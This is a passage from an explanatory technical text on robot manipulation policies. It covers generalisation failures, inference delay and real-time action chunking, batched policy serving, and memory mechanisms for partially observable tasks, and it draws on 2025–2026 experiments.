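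During training, a network can learn to rely on any visual cue that predicts the demonstrator's movement. If every recording shows the same white table, the network may use the table's edge to estimate how far to reach, and a patterned tablecloth can remove that cue. Pomerleau's driving network made the same kind of mistake when it relied on a ditch to steer.

A new object can call for a different grip, or the policy may associate a familiar object with a particular job. When Tien-Smith and colleagues swapped in objects from other tasks, success fell by 9 to 17 percentage points. Some skills still carried over. Every demonstration with a juggling ball ended with the ball in a bowl, but none of the policies put it there when told to place it next to something.

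**Wording.** In the same study, rephrasing the spatial instructions lowered success by 7 to 15 points, though the scene and task stayed the same. Rephrasing instructions that named the target directly did not affect two of the three policies. A policy can also have the opposite problem and ignore the instruction. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7* that if the robot always does the same thing in a given scene, the network can predict the movement from the image alone and learns to disregard the instruction.

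One of the cup scenes from Spa-Bench shows how such a failure unfolds. In training, the term "upside-down" comes up with a striped cup, a brown cup and a spice container, but never with a white cup. The robot has practised moving an upside-down white cup, but only with the instruction "Move a white cup into the bowl". In the test, two white cups stand on the table, one upright and one upside down, and the instruction asks for the upside-down one. A typical failed rollout goes like this:

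1. The policy receives two camera images, the arm's joint readings and the instruction.
2. "White cup" matches both cups. In training, whenever an instruction described the state of a white cup, the right cup was one that wasn't upside down. The first action chunk moves the arm towards the upright cup.
3. The next images show the gripper close to an upright white cup. In the demonstrations, such images come just before the gripper closes, and the demonstrators had no reason to turn back.
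4. The gripper closes, lifts the cup and releases it in the bowl, all without a slip.
5. The evaluator records a failure: right kind of object, wrong one.

The study's labels show which cup the robot took, but the reasons in steps 2 and 3 are inferred from the training data. This failure differs from compounding error because only the instruction is unfamiliar. Once the arm starts moving, every image resembles a successful demonstration, so nothing in the scene prompts the policy to change course.

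### What $\pi_{0.7}$ changes and what still fails

Physical Intelligence's next model, $\pi_{0.7}$, appeared in April 2026. It receives more information about the task than an instruction, in two main forms:

- **Labels on the quality of each recording.** During training, the model sees how long an attempt took, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. This allows the developers to include clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the model to copy them. In use, they ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.
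- **Pictures of the next goal.** A separate image model, which has learned from web images and video, draws what the robot's cameras should see once the current step is complete. The policy then has to find the movement that leads from the present view to that picture, which can be easier than working out what an unusual instruction means.

Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight versions of the model on laundry recordings. With labels, the model kept improving as they added worse recordings, but without labels it could get worse. They also found that removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth. This supports the view that variety in the data matters as well as quantity.

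The robot then received 14 sequences of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. It followed considerably more of the instructions than $\pi_{0.5}$ and $\pi_{0.6}$. It could also go against habits in its training data, such as by putting dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. It needed the goal pictures to move food from the microwave to the fridge, since all its recordings went the other way. The policy also folded shirts with an 80% success rate on a heavy industrial arm that had never folded laundry. Ten experienced operators, who were also folding shirts with that arm for the first time, reached 81%.

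These are the company's own tests. Ai and colleagues point out that the success rate is often above 90% on tasks from the training data but 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. At the lower rate, a household robot given five unfamiliar chores would fail one or two on average.

It is also hard to tell which tasks are unfamiliar. The developers hadn't collected any demonstrations of cooking with an air fryer, but when they searched the training data, they found two recordings of a robot handling an air fryer's basket in a home and related recordings in a public dataset. Some of the tasks behind the 60% to 80% success rate may therefore resemble the training data more than the developers realised, and the rate could be lower in a truly new setting.

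Robots still need a person's help with long unfamiliar tasks. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a robot told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The developers then trained a second model on these spoken steps to give the instructions itself, and on five tasks it roughly matched the human coach. This removes the need for new demonstrations by remote control, but a person still has to coach the robot through each new task several times first.

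## Acting on old information: a robot run with added delay

In June 2025, Black and colleagues tested how a policy performs when its actions arrive late. They ran $\pi_{0.5}$ on real robots in six tasks and, in some trials, added 100 or 200 milliseconds to the inference delay to imitate a larger model or a distant server. In one task, a robot with two arms picked up a match and a matchbox, struck the match, lit a candle and dropped the match in a bowl.

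Even without the addition, the delay was 109 milliseconds on the fixed arms and 139 on a mobile robot, which had a slower computer and a slower connection. Engineers usually count the delay in control steps:

$$d = \lfloor \delta / \Delta t \rfloor$$

Here $\delta$ is the delay and $\Delta t$ is the time between two actions, 20 milliseconds. A typical delay of 120 milliseconds is 6 steps, and the added delays raise it to about 11 and 16 steps. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 6 centimetres in 6 steps and 16 centimetres in 16 steps.

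### Pausing to compute, or computing on the move

In the simplest way to run a policy, the robot executes 25 actions, takes a new observation and stands still until the next chunk of actions arrives. With a delay of about 90 milliseconds, the arm is motionless for 15% of the time, and adding 200 milliseconds raises that to 37%. When the new chunk arrives, the observation still matches the arm's position and is out of date only for things that move by themselves. But the demonstrators didn't pause every half second, so the robot's stop-and-start motion doesn't match the training data.

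The alternative is to compute the next chunk while the arm executes the current one. This removes the pauses, but the arm has moved by the time the new actions are ready. The controller skips the first six actions because they were meant for moments that have already passed.

Under either scheme, a part on a conveyor at 0.3 metres per second moves 15 centimetres while the arm executes its 25 actions. With 120 milliseconds of added delay, the last action is based on an image 0.62 seconds old, and the part has moved almost 19 centimetres since that image was taken. To aim ahead of the part, the policy would need the belt's speed, which a single image doesn't show.

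### When two good plans meet

The delay also makes conflicts between successive chunks more harmful, such as when one chunk moves the hand over an obstacle and the next moves it under. Suppose the computer starts computing the new chunk after the third action of the old one. When the new chunk is ready seven steps later, the hand is already rising, and the switch jerks it downwards with an acceleration that no demonstration contains.

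A common remedy is temporal ensembling, which averages the actions that overlapping chunks contain for the same moment. This makes the motion less jerky, but the average of two good actions can be a bad one, just as averaging a path to the left of a vase with one to the right leads into the vase. Black and colleagues also tested the methods on 12 fast simulated tasks, such as throwing, catching and balancing, and averaging did poorly even with no delay.

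### How real-time chunking joins the plans

Their own method, real-time chunking (RTC), treats the problem like repairing a photograph with a missing corner. The part of the plan that will certainly run is given, and the network fills in the rest to fit it. With the settings from the robot tests, one cycle goes as follows:

1. The arm has executed 25 of the 50 actions in its chunk. The cameras supply a new observation, and the arm continues with the remaining 25.
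2. The software forecasts the delay by taking the longest of the last ten. If that is six steps, the next six actions will run whatever the network produces.
3. The network turns noise into a new chunk in five steps. At each step, the algorithm compares the emerging chunk with what remains of the old one and pushes it towards the old one.
4. When the new chunk is ready, the arm switches to it at the seventh action.

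The strength of the push depends on the action's position $i$ in the new chunk, counted from zero:

$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s \\ 0 & i \ge H-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}$$

$H$ is the chunk length (50) and $s$ is the number of actions the robot executes before each new observation (25). For a delay of six steps, the first six actions have the full weight of 1. The seventh has a weight of 0.88, the sixteenth 0.19 and the twenty-fifth almost 0. The last 25 lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so it does not constrain them. The gradual decrease matters because six fixed actions often constrain the network too little, and it could match them and then veer off under the obstacle anyway.

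RTC works with an already trained policy, but its extra calculation lengthens each pass of the network from 76 to 97 milliseconds. It also relies on a forecast of the delay, which, as *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) points out, fluctuates with network traffic, graphics card load and the command queue. If the delay exceeds the forecast, the arm keeps running old actions into the stretch where the new chunk was partly free to differ from them, and a small jump can return when the arm switches chunks.

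### What the added delay did

The six tasks were lighting a candle, plugging in both ends of an Ethernet cable, making a bed, folding a shirt that was already flat, folding crumpled clothes from a bin, and putting dishes in a sink. Black and colleagues tested each method ten times per task at each delay it could run with, for a total of 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time. They measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken.

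| Method | No added delay | 100 or 200 ms added |
|---|---|---|
| Pause between chunks | ran, with lower throughput than RTC | throughput fell in proportion to the delay |
| Average overlapping chunks, new chunk every 25 actions | ran, with lower throughput than RTC | shook until the protective stop triggered |
| Average overlapping chunks, new chunk as often as possible | ran, with lower throughput than RTC | shook until the protective stop triggered |
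| RTC | highest throughput | no loss of throughput |

RTC's lead was statistically significant only with added delay. The shaking is probably what happens in any control loop that corrects late, as when someone adjusts a shower at the end of a long pipe. By the time a correction takes effect, the arm has moved past the point where the correction was needed, and the next one pushes the arm back too far.

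RTC was also faster than pausing even after Black and colleagues subtracted the time spent paused, because the robot made fewer mistakes and repeated fewer steps. On most tasks, poorly joined chunks mainly slowed the pausing robot down, since it could retry until time ran out and often reached a score similar to RTC's. Lighting the candle allowed no retries, so a mistake could make the attempt fail, and RTC scored clearly higher.

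Blankets, dishes and cables also stay still while the network computes, so the experiment is a much better test of whether a policy can cope with the arm's own movement during the delay than of whether it can cope with objects that move on their own.

### A test in which RTC did worse

*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the trouble with delay to training. The network learns to predict a whole chunk of actions from one observation. In use, the arm takes the first few actions from the previous chunk instead, so the rest of the new chunk starts from a situation the network didn't plan for. In training, the paper's method, REMAC, ignores a random number of early actions when it scores the network's output. It also gradually replaces the demonstrators' actions in the network's input with the network's own predictions.

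On the same simulated tasks, switching chunks without precautions solved 83% of trials with no delay and 45% with a delay of four steps. REMAC solved 89% and 78%. The researchers then tested a real arm running $\pi_0$ on grasping objects such as a Rubik's cube only a centimetre narrower than the gripper's opening. The robot completed on average 81% of the steps in the hardest grasping task with REMAC, 75% with RTC, 67% with pauses and 46% when it switched chunks without precautions.

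When they added 75 or 150 milliseconds of delay, RTC got much worse, although Black and colleagues had found no loss with 200. Compared with Black and colleagues' set-up, RTC's extra calculation took 55 to 64 milliseconds instead of 21, the arm took 15 actions a second instead of 50, and it executed 8 from each chunk instead of 25. Each team also had more reason to tune its own method than its rival's. The safest reading is that RTC can tolerate long delays, but only with settings that a new user may not get right.

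RTC makes the new actions fit the old ones, but the network still works from the arm's position at the start of the computation, which is out of date by the time of the switch. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) lists two newer methods, VLASH and FutureRTC, that predict the conditions at the moment of the switch and give the network those instead.

### Smooth motion and fast reaction

A robot can move smoothly and still respond late. In *FASTER*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate smoothness from response time by asking how long a robot takes to respond to a sudden event, such as a ball coming over a net.

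The answer depends on when the event happens. If it comes just before the camera takes a picture, the robot responds after one inference delay, $T_{\text{inf}}$. If it comes just after, the robot first has to wait for the next picture. For a robot that computes while moving, the next picture comes after the time it spends executing actions, $T_{\text{exec}}$. For one that pauses, it comes after $T_{\text{inf}} + T_{\text{exec}}$. Events are equally likely at any point in the cycle, so the average reaction time lies halfway between the best and worst cases:

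$$\text{pausing: } 1.5\,T_{\text{inf}} + 0.5\,T_{\text{exec}} \qquad\quad \text{computing on the move: } T_{\text{inf}} + 0.5\,T_{\text{exec}}$$

With a delay of 0.12 seconds and half a second of execution, computing while the robot moves removes the pauses but shortens the average reaction time by only 0.06 seconds, from 0.43 to 0.37. RTC has the same timing, and because it pulls the new plan towards the old one, it may weaken the first response further.

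Lu and colleagues' method, also called FASTER, shortens the wait for the first action. They noticed that the early actions of a chunk are easier to predict than the late ones, since the arm can't move far in so little time. FASTER therefore finishes the first action after the first of the ten steps that turn noise into actions, and sends it to the robot while the network computes the rest. The table gives the average reaction times that they calculated for $\pi_{0.5}$ from measured delays, with the robot starting a new chunk as often as each graphics card allows.

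| Method | Fast graphics card (RTX 4090) | Cheaper card (RTX 4060) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause between chunks | 170 ms | 622 ms |
| Compute on the move | 130 ms | 470 ms |
| FASTER | 112 ms | 372 ms |

They also trained $\pi_{0.5}$ to play table tennis from about 14 minutes of demonstrations. The pausing version failed to respond to incoming balls. A later version of RTC, which is trained to continue from given actions, scored somewhat better than plain switching because its swing was smoother. FASTER scored best on both cards because the arm started earlier and had time to turn the racket. Its actions may be slightly less accurate, since the network uses less computation on the first ones.

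### One server, many robots

A mobile robot has limited room and power for a large graphics card, so an operator with many robots may prefer to run the policy on a shared server. The delay then also depends on the other robots' requests. In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) measured 73 milliseconds for one $\pi_{0.5}$ request on a data-centre card and 211 milliseconds for five requests processed together. Handling the five in turn would take 365 milliseconds, so grouping them saves time overall, but each robot waits longer than it would alone. On a faster card, the group of five took 87 milliseconds.

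If a robot waits too long for new actions, it runs out and stops, which engineers call starvation. In a simulation where robots shared a server and all did work that needed frequent updates, they had no action to execute in about 1% of control steps with two robots, 11% with four and 37% with ten.

Bansal and colleagues then ran ten real arms that sorted Lego bricks. In one test, one arm picked moving bricks off a turntable while the other nine sorted stationary bricks. A scheduler that predicted when each arm would run out of actions and gave the turntable arm priority raised the total number of bricks sorted by up to 18% over simpler schedulers. The turntable arm sorted about twice as many bricks as it did when the server served whichever arm would run out first. When half the arms worked at turntables, giving them priority made the others do worse. When all ten did the same job, the choice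 of scheduler made little difference.

*Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (2026) reports that one data-centre card could serve fewer robots as they needed faster updates: all 32 virtual robots in the test if each chunk of actions lasted a second, eight if it lasted half a second and only one if it lasted a quarter of a second. These figures assume no network delay. *MotionServe* (2026) describes a system that recovers some of the loss by scheduling observations according to how many actions each robot has left, which cut the average stall by 33% to 43%.

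In simulations by Bansal and colleagues, running a policy on a remote server stayed practical with up to 50 milliseconds of network delay, about the time for a round trip between the US coasts. Losing the connection is worse than this delay. A chunk of 50 actions lasts one second at $\pi_0$'s rate, and after that the robot needs some way to stop safely. The section on the Figure AI lawsuit mentions a humanoid that fell after losing its connection.

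### Committing to a plan or reacting to the world

Looking more often gives a robot fresher information, but it can ruin a delicate movement. In *React When You Need To*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an arm running $\pi_{0.5}$ pick up a cube and carry it to a plate while a person repeatedly put a hand in its way. In another task, the person kept moving the plate. They varied how long the robot waited between finishing one computation and starting the next, and each reported number comes from 20 attempts.

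| When the next computation starts | Picks up the cube (obstacle still) | Avoids the moving hand | Places the object on the moving plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the chunk, with a pause | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 45 actions after the last one | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| 5 actions after the last one | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Immediately after the last one | 0% | 95% | 30% |
| RTC | 0% | 95% | 40% |
| When the scene changes | 100% | 100% | 85% |

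With infrequent observations, the robots picked up every cube but hit the hand every time. With frequent observations, they dodged the hand but failed at the grasp, mostly because a fingertip pressed on the cube and pushed it away. Frequent switching between chunks seems to disturb the last few millimetres of the approach. On the moving plate, even constant recomputation did worse than a short wait.

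The RTC row is puzzling. RTC executed 28 actions from each chunk, and a version with a fixed wait of 25 actions executed 30, so the two took in new observations almost equally often. Yet the fixed version picked up every cube and never avoided the hand, the reverse of RTC's result, so something other than the update rate must explain the difference. RTC's poor result with the cubes is also surprising because it could strike a match in another laboratory. The comparison between short and long waits is more informative because the researchers changed only the timing.

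The paper's own method, in the last row, commits to a long plan but abandons it when a change in the scene calls for a new one. Up to 15 times a second, a small network compares the current camera image with the one the policy used to compute the current chunk. The network is trained on demonstrations to estimate how far the change would make a person depart from the policy's plan. If the estimate is high twice in a row, the policy immediately starts computing a new chunk.

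Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Switch* that the errors in a chunk cluster at the moments when one stage of a task changes to the next, for example when the hand stops approaching and starts to close. These moments are harder to time the further ahead they lie, which is a weakness of long plans. They trained the network to predict these moments and tested it on a real pick-and-place task, with RTC running in every case. The ordinary policy succeeded in 36% of 50 trials when it executed 5 actions per chunk and in 48% when it executed 20. With the predicted timing, the success rate at 20 actions was 66%. On a simulated benchmark, however, the ordinary policy did best with 10 actions per chunk, so executing more actions per chunk helps only up to a point.

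Another option is to generate several candidate chunks and choose among them using an observation taken just before the switch, as in *PACT-VLA* (2026). With a four-step delay, this method raised average success on the simulated tasks by 15 percentage points over RTC. If the scene changes during the delay, however, the method can choose only among plans generated from an observation taken before the change.

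A robot therefore still has to choose between committing to a plan and reacting to changes, but it no longer has to make that choice once for the whole task. In Wu and colleagues' method, the small network makes the choice, after training on 160 demonstrations with disturbances for each task. If it misses an unfamiliar kind of change, the arm can follow its old plan for up to 1.5 seconds. Even a successful response takes time. In one trial, the robot switched to a new chunk 0.2 seconds after the person pushed the plate. A hand moving at one metre per second covers 20 centimetres in that time, and until the new actions arrive, only the controllers below the policy can limit the force of a collision.

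## Forgetting what cannot be seen: robots on tasks that need memory

A robot's current camera image can leave out what the robot needs to know. Ten minutes into cleaning a kitchen, an image of the sink doesn't show whether the robot has already scrubbed the back of the plate in it, or whether the fridge door behind the robot is open. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence published Multi-Scale Embodied Memory, a method for adding memory to its $\pi_{0.6}$ policy. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested the method on jobs that take up to fifteen minutes.

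A task is partially observable when the current sensor readings don't determine the state that matters for the next action. Three of the situations that MEM has to handle show how this happens:

- **A closed drawer.** A person puts an object into one of four drawers while the robot's cameras are running, and the robot then has to fetch it. With the drawers shut, the current image contains no clue. Without memory, $\pi_{0.6}$ opened the right one 25% of the time, which is pure chance.
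- **A hand in the way.** As the arm reaches for a small object, it blocks the camera's view of it. An image from a second earlier would still show the object.
- **A count.** The robot has to put exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder, and the grinder may look much the same after one scoop as after two.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter test: a task needs memory if two different histories can lead to the same picture but require different actions. By this test, a long task doesn't necessarily need memory. Folding a shirt can take minutes, but the shape of the half-folded shirt usually shows which fold comes next.

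### Counting to two without memory

The scoops can be worked through exactly. Suppose every demonstration uses two scoops and the beans look the same after each. In half of the recorded moments with this picture, the demonstrator fetches another scoop, and in the other half the demonstrator puts the lid back on. A memoryless policy that imitates this mixture continues or stops with equal chance. Given that it takes the first scoop, it has to continue once and then stop once to get the right result:

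$$P(\text{exactly 2}) = \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$$

If every demonstration uses two scoops, a policy that cannot remember how many it has added may be equally likely to stop or continue after each one. It then stops after one scoop half of the time, after two a quarter of the time, and after three or more a quarter of the time. The average is two scoops, as in the demonstrations, but three attempts out of four are wrong. Torne and colleagues report that the memoryless $\pi_{0.6}$ scored 50% on the choice of whether to add another scoop, which matches the even odds assumed here.

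Better training can't fix this, because perfect imitation is already the best a memoryless policy can do. If the policy continues with probability $q$ after each scoop and the recipe needs $n$ scoops, it gets the count right with probability $q^{\,n-1}(1-q)$. This is highest at $q=(n-1)/n$, which is the share of "continue" moments in the demonstrations. At that value, the policy succeeds 25% of the time for two scoops, 15% for three and 8% for five.

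*Remember what you did?* (2026) reports the same limit in a simulated task where a robot has to push a T-shaped block to three goals in any order without repeating one. As the number of demonstrations rose from 80 to 320, the success rate of a policy without memory moved between 26% and 56% with no clear trend. The same kind of policy with a memory of its past actions improved from 42% to 94%.

### Why more frames can make a policy worse

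Researchers have tried for years to give robots memory by showing the network the last few images as well as the current one, often with disappointing results. One reason is that the earlier images offer an easy shortcut that doesn't help with the task.

If the gripper closes once and opens once in a ten-second demonstration with 50 commands a second, a network that always repeats the previous gripper command gets 498 of the 500 commands right, or 99.6%. But when this network controls the robot, the gripper starts open and never closes. This is called the copycat problem. It can occur even when the network isn't given its past commands, because two successive images or joint readings show which way the arm was moving and how fast.

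The copycat problem is a case of causal confusion, in which a policy treats a symptom of the right action as its cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described causal confusion in 2019 with the example of a car that has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on video that includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, instead of when a pedestrian steps into the road. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, but once the network is driving, the light comes on only if the network itself brakes. Physical Intelligence cites causal confusion as one way a badly designed memory can harm a policy.

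A longer input is also more likely to differ from the training data, since few demonstrations, if any, include a history of three missed grasps. In the talk *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*, Torne (2026) named distribution shift and a lack of data as reasons why policies with memory often do worse, and added that they take longer to train and run.

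### How MEM divides the work

MEM keeps two records of the past. One is a short video of recent seconds, and the other is a written summary of everything before that. Two parts of the model use them:

$$\pi_{\text{HL}}(l_{t+1}, m_{t+1} \mid o_t, m_t, g) \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{LL}}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-K:t},\, l_{t+1},\, g)$$

The high-level part $\pi_{\text{HL}}$ takes the current observation $o_t$, the existing notes $m_t$ and the overall goal $g$, and outputs new notes $m_{t+1}$ and the next subtask $l_{t+1}$, such as "pick up the bowl". The low-level part $\pi_{\text{LL}}$ takes that subtask and the last few observations, from $K$ steps ago until now, and outputs the action chunk. The high-level part runs less often because subtasks change slowly.

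To teach the robot's model to write notes, the developers started from recordings divided into labelled subtasks. They gave a language model the list of subtasks, each marked as a success or failure, and had it summarise what still mattered for the rest of the job. They told it to drop needless detail, so "a light green bowl, a dark blue bowl and a bright yellow bowl" in a cabinet became three bowls in a cabinet. The robot's model then learned to produce these summaries itself.

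The video part received six images, taken one second apart, during general training. When fine-tuning it for particular tasks, the developers used up to 18 images covering 54 seconds.

### What the robots did with and without it

In one test, the robot had to collect the ingredients and utensils for a recipe from cabinets, drawers and the fridge, and close the doors afterwards. The training data covered 42 recipes, and the test used five of them in kitchens not in the data. In another, it had to clean a kitchen, which took about eight subtasks, including washing dishes with soap and putting food away. Each policy had ten attempts per recipe or task.

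$\pi_{0.6}$ with both kinds of memory did much better than $\pi_{0.6}$ alone, and removing either kind hurt. The failures differed according to what was missing:

- Without the video, the robot could get stuck washing one plate or wiping one surface indefinitely, since a single image doesn't show how long it has been at it.
- Without the notes, it lost track of which recipe steps it had finished and which doors it had opened.
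- With a plain list of all past subtasks instead of a summary, it did much worse than with the summary. After a few missed grasps, the list read "pick up bowl, pick up bowl, pick up bowl", which almost never happens in demonstrations. MEM's notes are supposed to stay unchanged until the bowl is actually in the gripper.

Memory also helped with short tasks that don't seem to need it. In one, the robot had to pick up a chopstick from a table set lower than in the recordings, so it often closed its fingers at the wrong height. In the other, it had to open a fridge with no visible sign of which side the hinge was on. After a failure, a person took over and showed the right movement, and the developers fine-tuned $\pi_{0.6}$ on these corrections with and without memory. The version with memory learned to change its approach after a failure, while the other mostly repeated the same mistake. (A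 runtime monitor can use such loops as a sign of failure.)

The fridge test counted an attempt as a success if the robot needed no more than four grasps. A policy that chose a side at random each time would meet this limit in 15 of 16 attempts, assuming that it always succeeds on the correct side. The memoryless policy did worse because it made the same wrong choice each time it saw the same image, instead of choosing at random as it did with the scoops.

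These are the company's own tests, and ten attempts give only a rough measure. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. The large gaps are probably real, but small ones could easily be due to chance.

Torne and colleagues also found that MEM matched the memoryless $\pi_{0.6}$ on difficult tasks that don't need memory, such as folding laundry and assembling a cardboard box. Causal confusion would have made MEM worse. They attribute the result to their varied training data, which includes clumsy and slow recordings and internet video, because a shortcut like repeating the last action is less reliable in such a mixture. They didn't test this explanation directly, but they did show that the general training matters for using memory, since a version that received the video part only during fine-tuning did noticeably worse on the memory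 tasks.

### Remembering actions instead of images

Another remedy is to train the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, which forces it to keep some information about what it has done. CAMP, the Compressed Action Memory Policy from *Remember what you did?*, takes this idea furthest:

1. At every step, a small recurrent network updates a summary of 64 numbers from the previous action, joint readings and camera image.
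2. In a first round of training, the network has to reconstruct all of the robot's past actions in the episode from this summary, but only their rough shape. Each action dimension becomes a sum of 32 smooth waves, a technique that image compression also uses.
3. Before the policy sees the summary, the software replaces it with the nearest of 128 stored patterns.
4. The policy learns to act on the current images and this pattern, first with the memory network frozen and then with both training together.

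Compressing the memory matters as much as having it. On the task with three goals, success fell from 94% to 60% without step 3, because the policy tied its actions to the details of particular demonstrations. During the last stage of training, success rose from 80% to 94% even though the summary recorded the past less accurately, with reconstruction error rising from 0.35 to 1.46. Rough memory probably also protects against copying the latest command, since it loses most of that command's fine detail.

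The real-robot tests used 100 demonstrations per task and compared CAMP with four other policies, including $\pi_{0.5}$.

| Task | What the current image doesn't show | Best of the other four | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block to several goals | which goals are done | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Swap two cans | which can has already moved | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wipe two identical plates with two different brushes | which plate and brush come next | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
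| Find the slot that a peg fits | which slots have already failed | 5 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The rise from 0% to 70% is evidence that memory was missing, and the individual failures are consistent with this. On the plate task, $\pi_{0.5}$ reliably picked up the first brush but then wiped the same plate endlessly. On the peg task, the best memoryless policy succeeded in a third of its attempts, about the rate expected from guessing once among three slots.

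But seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. Lack of memory also can't explain every failure. $\pi_{0.5}$ got 0 of 15 on the peg task, where two other policies could succeed with a lucky first guess, so it probably had trouble with the insertion itself.

CAMP's training target is a record of what the robot did, which suits tasks where the robot's own actions create the hidden state. It is less obviously suited to tasks where someone else does, such as when a person puts something in a drawer. Torne and colleagues tested a memory containing only past joint readings and found that it performed poorly in that case. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulation, with average success rates of 63% when the memory stored images and 43% when it stored joint readings.

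### Memory inside a video model

Some policies first predict what the cameras will show next and then derive actions from that prediction. *Memory VAM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory to two such policies. A small network condenses the images from the whole episode and passes the result to both the video predictor and the part that chooses actions. Another component learns to recognise when the task is finished, using only the fact that the last images of each demonstration show a completed task.

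On ten simulated tasks with 20 attempts each, adding memory raised average success from 5% to 42.5% for one policy and from 3% to 40.5% for the other. In the first policy, adding memory only to the action part raised the average to just 7.5%, while adding it only to the video predictor raised it to 28.5%. Without memory, the predictor may predict that the robot will repeat a finished step, and the robot's actions are then based on that wrong prediction.

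Counting remained difficult. The first policy succeeded in 90% of attempts when it had to repeat a movement with a bowl three times, but in 35% for five repetitions and 0% for seven. On real robots, the method succeeded in 78% of attempts at picking up a toy a set number of times, 80% at returning an object to its original place, and 75% at a shell game in which a person hides a toy under a cup and may swap the cups.

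### Different tasks need different memories

Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called HIDE to compare memory methods in simulation. Of its 15 tasks, five require counting repetitions, five require recalling something the cameras saw earlier, and five require keeping track of finished steps. The researchers trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task and tested it 25 times on each. SEEK is their own method, and SAM2Act+ is SAM2Act with a memory of past images.

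| Policy | Memory | Counting | Recall | Progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | no | 6% | 25% | 13% | 14% |
| SAM2Act | no | 42% | 39% | 47% | 43% |
| SAM2Act+ | yes | 46% | 46% | 61% | 51% |
| SEEK | yes | 62% | 59% | 68% | 63% |

The gap between the two memoryless policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ and SAM2Act, is larger than the gap between SAM2Act and SEEK. Most of $\pi_{0.5}$'s poor result must therefore come from something other than its lack of memory, such as the simulated robot or the small amount of data. The comparison between SAM2Act and the methods built on it is better evidence about memory.

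SEEK combines three mechanisms, and each helped most with a different kind of task. A counter that goes up when the policy predicts the end of a stage added 14 points on counting. A window of the latest interactions added 12 points on progress, and retrieving one older image that resembles the current one added 12 points on recall. A window of two entries did not help with counting (44%, against 46% with no window), but six entries raised the score to 62%. On four real tasks, such as pushing a button a given number of times or searching for a hidden piece, SEEK averaged 89%, SAM2Act+ 47% and $\pi_{0.5}$ 13%.

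In HIDE, the cameras see the whole scene. *ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested robots that also have to look for things. A simulated humanoid works in a half-circle around itself that is too wide for a single view, so it has to turn its head and body to search. There are 35 tasks, with 100 demonstrations each. Some tests used familiar surroundings, while others had new backgrounds, new lighting and more clutter.

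| Policy | What it stores | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | nothing | 17% | 2% |
| MemER | past images that a planning model selects | 35% | 23% |
| The researchers' policy | nothing | 27% | 6% |
| The researchers' policy | an image after each action chunk (last 12) | 63% | 48% |

In MemER, which Sridhar and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model chooses a few images to keep and sets the next subtask for a second model, which moves the robot. In the ActiveArena tests, MemER did better than $\pi_{0.5}$ but much worse than a policy that stored images at regular intervals.

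Li and colleagues also sorted the failures by what the robot had seen. In 41% of $\pi_{0.5}$'s failures in familiar scenes, the cameras had shown every relevant object at some point, but not all were in the final view. In another 21%, the robot had never found them all. With the best memory, these shares fell to 6% and 2%. In the remaining 92% of failures, every relevant object was in view, but the robot still made the wrong choice or movement.

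Eight real tasks involved opening containers or moving things aside to find an object and put it in a basket. Over 20 attempts each, $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 24%, MemER 34%, and the policy with regular storage 56%.

### What memory costs, and what a wrong one does

Each extra image adds computing time, and with it the delay that makes a robot act on old information. Vision networks divide an image into small patches and compare them with one another. With $n$ patches per image and $K$ images, comparing everything with everything takes on the order of $n^2K^2$ comparisons. MEM instead compares patches within each image and, in every fourth layer, also compares each patch with the same patch in earlier images. This takes on the order of

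$$Kn^2 + nK^2$$

For 18 images of 1,000 patches each, that is about 18 million comparisons instead of 324 million. The network then discards the patches of the old images, so its larger language part receives no more data than from a single image. Torne and colleagues found that without these savings, a few images pushed the delay past the limit for delicate work.

Selecting which images to keep saves memory on the graphics card. In ActiveArena, a version of the policy with a planner that kept only a few images used 46% less graphics memory at the peak of training and scored 61% in familiar scenes, instead of 63%.

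A policy that stores the wrong images can do worse than one with no memory. Li and colleagues tried storing an image only when the policy predicted that a new subtask had begun. With room for six images, it succeeded 24% of the time in familiar scenes, against 27% without any memory. On tasks where the robot had to handle an object to learn something about it, such as turning a can round to read the date, successes fell from 15 to 2 in 250 attempts. If the prediction comes late, the date may no longer face the camera, and the policy then has to make its choice from images that don't show it. When an image was instead stored whenever the robot moved, small tremors filled the memory with near-identical pictures.

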